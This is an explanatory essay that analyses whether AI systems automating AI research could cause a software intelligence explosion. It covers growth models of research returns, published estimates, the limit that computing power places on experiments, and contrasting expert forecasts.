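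Hall calculated that a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But it would still have to wait three months for the results of a three-month experiment.

Running many copies of a system at once could matter more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues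 say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. The figure would be smaller if the company kept some of its computing for customers.

Twenty million copies would not be twenty million times as productive as one, since many would have the same ideas. Neither speed nor copying produces lasting acceleration. If automation made research five times faster overnight, the pace would jump once, then start to fall if improvements became harder to find. Progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers only if the third claim is true.

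### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard way to test the third claim. Let A be the level of software, measured so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let E be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × E × A⁻ᵇ

Here c is a constant, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of A requires 2ᵇ times as much research as the last, or twice as much if b is 1.

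While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E is proportional to A, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A × A⁻ᵇ, or A¹⁻ᵇ, so it rises as the software improves if b is less than 1 and falls if b is more than 1.

Researchers usually quote the returns to research, r = 1/b, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻¹ times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the next few are:

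| r | Length of each doubling, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Accelerates |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | Slows down |

When r is 2, the lengths shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings add up to only 41 months.

A loop that slows down can still outpace human developers for some time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case in which r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes one month, because a huge AI workforce has already sped up research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still become about 30 times better in under a year.

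### Where the model must fail

No software can become infinitely good in 41 months. Any set of computers has some best possible software, and r has to fall below 1 as a system approaches it. Nobody knows how far off that limit is. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a millionfold. A limit that distant would hardly slow progress toward it. In the r = 2 case, software reaches a millionfold improvement about a day before the 41 months are up.

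Waiting for training runs to finish is likely to matter much sooner. The sixth doubling in the r = 2 case takes about two months, but Chan and colleagues note that leading training runs can take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. Scaffold changes need no training, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours. However, frozen weights may limit how far such changes can go.

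The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some ideas depend on earlier ones. Economists developed this model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold goes far beyond the evidence.

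Progress may also be uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training before progress stalls. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a step that uses half of the computing, training can never become more than twice as efficient.

Finally, the model begins when AI does all the research. Before then, people may be needed for a shrinking list of tasks that hold up everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software at this stage. Efficiency gains allow more AI work to be done with the same computing power, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction is useful because a company could run ten times as many copies of a system and still be waiting for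 the same human decision.

### How large is r?

Fully automated AI research does not exist yet, so researchers estimate r from human research. When progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought uses a rough example from computer science in general, where the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent. This gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little weight on that figure.

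They put more weight on Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. It estimated r at 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because these studies miss most new capabilities and many improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of computing power. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the studies, and they rest on judgement rather than measurement.

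Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language modelling. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended below 1.

Counting papers misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers and computing spending between 2022 and 2025. In continuous annual rates, computing grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew by 1.15, while software efficiency grew by 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an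 r of about 0.96. This method has a similar flaw, since OpenAI also uses ideas from outside researchers. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r would be higher.

The choice of efficiency estimate can change the answer completely. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so r is 1. But they list estimates of annual efficiency gains ranging from 1.5 times for small-scale pretraining to 10 times for the whole training process, with 2.5 times for pretraining the largest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the annual gain at about 6 times.

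| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 6 times | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |

The higher values of r may be overestimates, because research effort may now be growing faster too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Dividing a recent efficiency gain by an older rate of growth in effort would overstate r.

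Another reason the estimates may be too high is that almost all the data come from years when computing was growing quickly, and some algorithms help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers working with a fixed supply of computers might therefore find fewer improvements than the historical record suggests.

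Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Their formula adds a number, λ, for how much a larger workforce increases the pace at any one time, and r becomes λ/b. The average values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for b. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a figure based on the same research as the sixfold estimate, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

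A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, even though a bigger workforce would probably duplicate some of its work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether r is above 1 and whether computing power limits research.

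### The computing bottleneck

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a larger workforce may end up waiting for them. A simple formula shows how severe this could be. Let L be research labour and K the computing available for experiments, and suppose that research output is:

R = 2LK/(L + K)

If L and K both start at 1, R is 1. Ten times as much labour raises R to only 1.8. With unlimited labour, K is negligible beside L in the denominator, so R approaches 2K, or 2, which is only double the original pace.

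This result depends on how easily labour can replace computing, for example by designing better experiments so that fewer are necessary. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above is one case of a more general one:

R = [(Lᵖ + Kᵖ)/2]^(1/p), where σ = 1/(1 − p)

When p is −1, this becomes the earlier formula, and σ is 0.5. Other values give very different results if K stays at 1:

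| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The third row corresponds to a case in Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* where unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. Any σ below 1 limits how much labour can speed up progress, but a 32-fold limit would still allow years of progress in a few months, while a twofold limit would not.

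When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts for less, so r must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is about one-third, which cuts all their estimates of r to below 1, and progress slows down. Their highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.6.

Much of the disagreement is about whether better software counts as extra computing for experiments. Forethought argues that it reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same machines. It also points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, so many large experiments may be unnecessary. The opposing view is that useful experiments have to be close in size to the best current model. If developers use better algorithms to build a bigger model, their experiments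 must grow with it, so they can run no more of them than before.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this question using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how the companies' mix of staff and computing changed as prices changed.

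As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research spending. This suggests that computing can easily replace labour, with σ estimated at 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting experiments as large as the latest models instead of total computing. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than computing prices fell, but wages still fell as a share of spending. This suggests that companies could not replace the experiments with staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

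With the equal weights used in the table, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research output by about 35 if the first estimate is right and leave it unchanged if σ is zero. The data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments per year, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

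### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues asked more directly how much a better model would have to help its developers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch's data, a one-point rise corresponds to about 15 per cent more effective computing, which can come from more computers or better algorithms. If r is 1, then after algorithms improve by 15 per cent, researchers need about 15 per cent more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. Progress can therefore accelerate by itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

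They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. Staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9 per cent per point. That is well below the threshold of 15 per cent, and the true figure is probably lower.

However, an average can hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

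The best score on the index has risen quickly, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, and Epoch reported that this beat the earlier trend. One model is not much evidence of a lasting change. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is stronger evidence, although Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

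A rise of 14 points a year corresponds to about an 8.6-fold increase in effective computing each year. If algorithms supply a sixfold gain, everything else supplies only a 1.4-fold gain. This calculation combines averages from different periods, but it fits *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders usually estimate.

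This weakens the argument that software can improve only as fast as training runs grow. It does much less to weaken the argument that experiments are a bottleneck, because Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train a fairly small final model and still need an enormous amount of computing to discover how to train it.

The growth model's prediction of acceleration also assumes fixed inputs, but companies have been adding staff, computers and AI agents. A faster rise in the index could therefore come from greater spending, even if r is below 1. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing, so progress could accelerate through investment even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires new data centres.

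### Opposed forecasts

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion. They could believe this and still think an explosion unlikely. In another 2025 study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked for the probability that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records said 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

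In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities and were less productive as a result. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason he changed his mind during 2026.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between the researcher Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

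Patel and Erdil probably disagree less about r than about when the growth model begins to apply. According to Whitfill and Wu, Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that returns to research might well be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence was mixed. But the model applies only once AI can do all the research, and Erdil's median date for full automation of work is ten years after Patel's date for superintelligence.

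They seem to disagree about whether skill gained on tasks with quick, reliable checks will carry over to the rest of AI research. A proof checker can check a proof within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of problems, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. If mathematics is a good guide to how fast AI will learn such work, Patel's date is reasonable. But if each hard-to-check skill needs its own data and experience, as Erdil's emphasis on good training data suggests, automation could stall on the last few tasks for years.

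Chen and colleagues give some support to the slower view. In the research they surveyed, systems improved themselves most where the checks were strongest, as with formal proofs, and least where a model had to assess its own work. Cunningham and colleagues also think that, in the near term, an acceleration in easily checked skills is more likely than a general one. They add that the narrower acceleration could lead to the general one, for example if a system searching for better benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learned new skills from very little data.

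The forecasts for 2027 differ enough that events could help show which is more accurate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.
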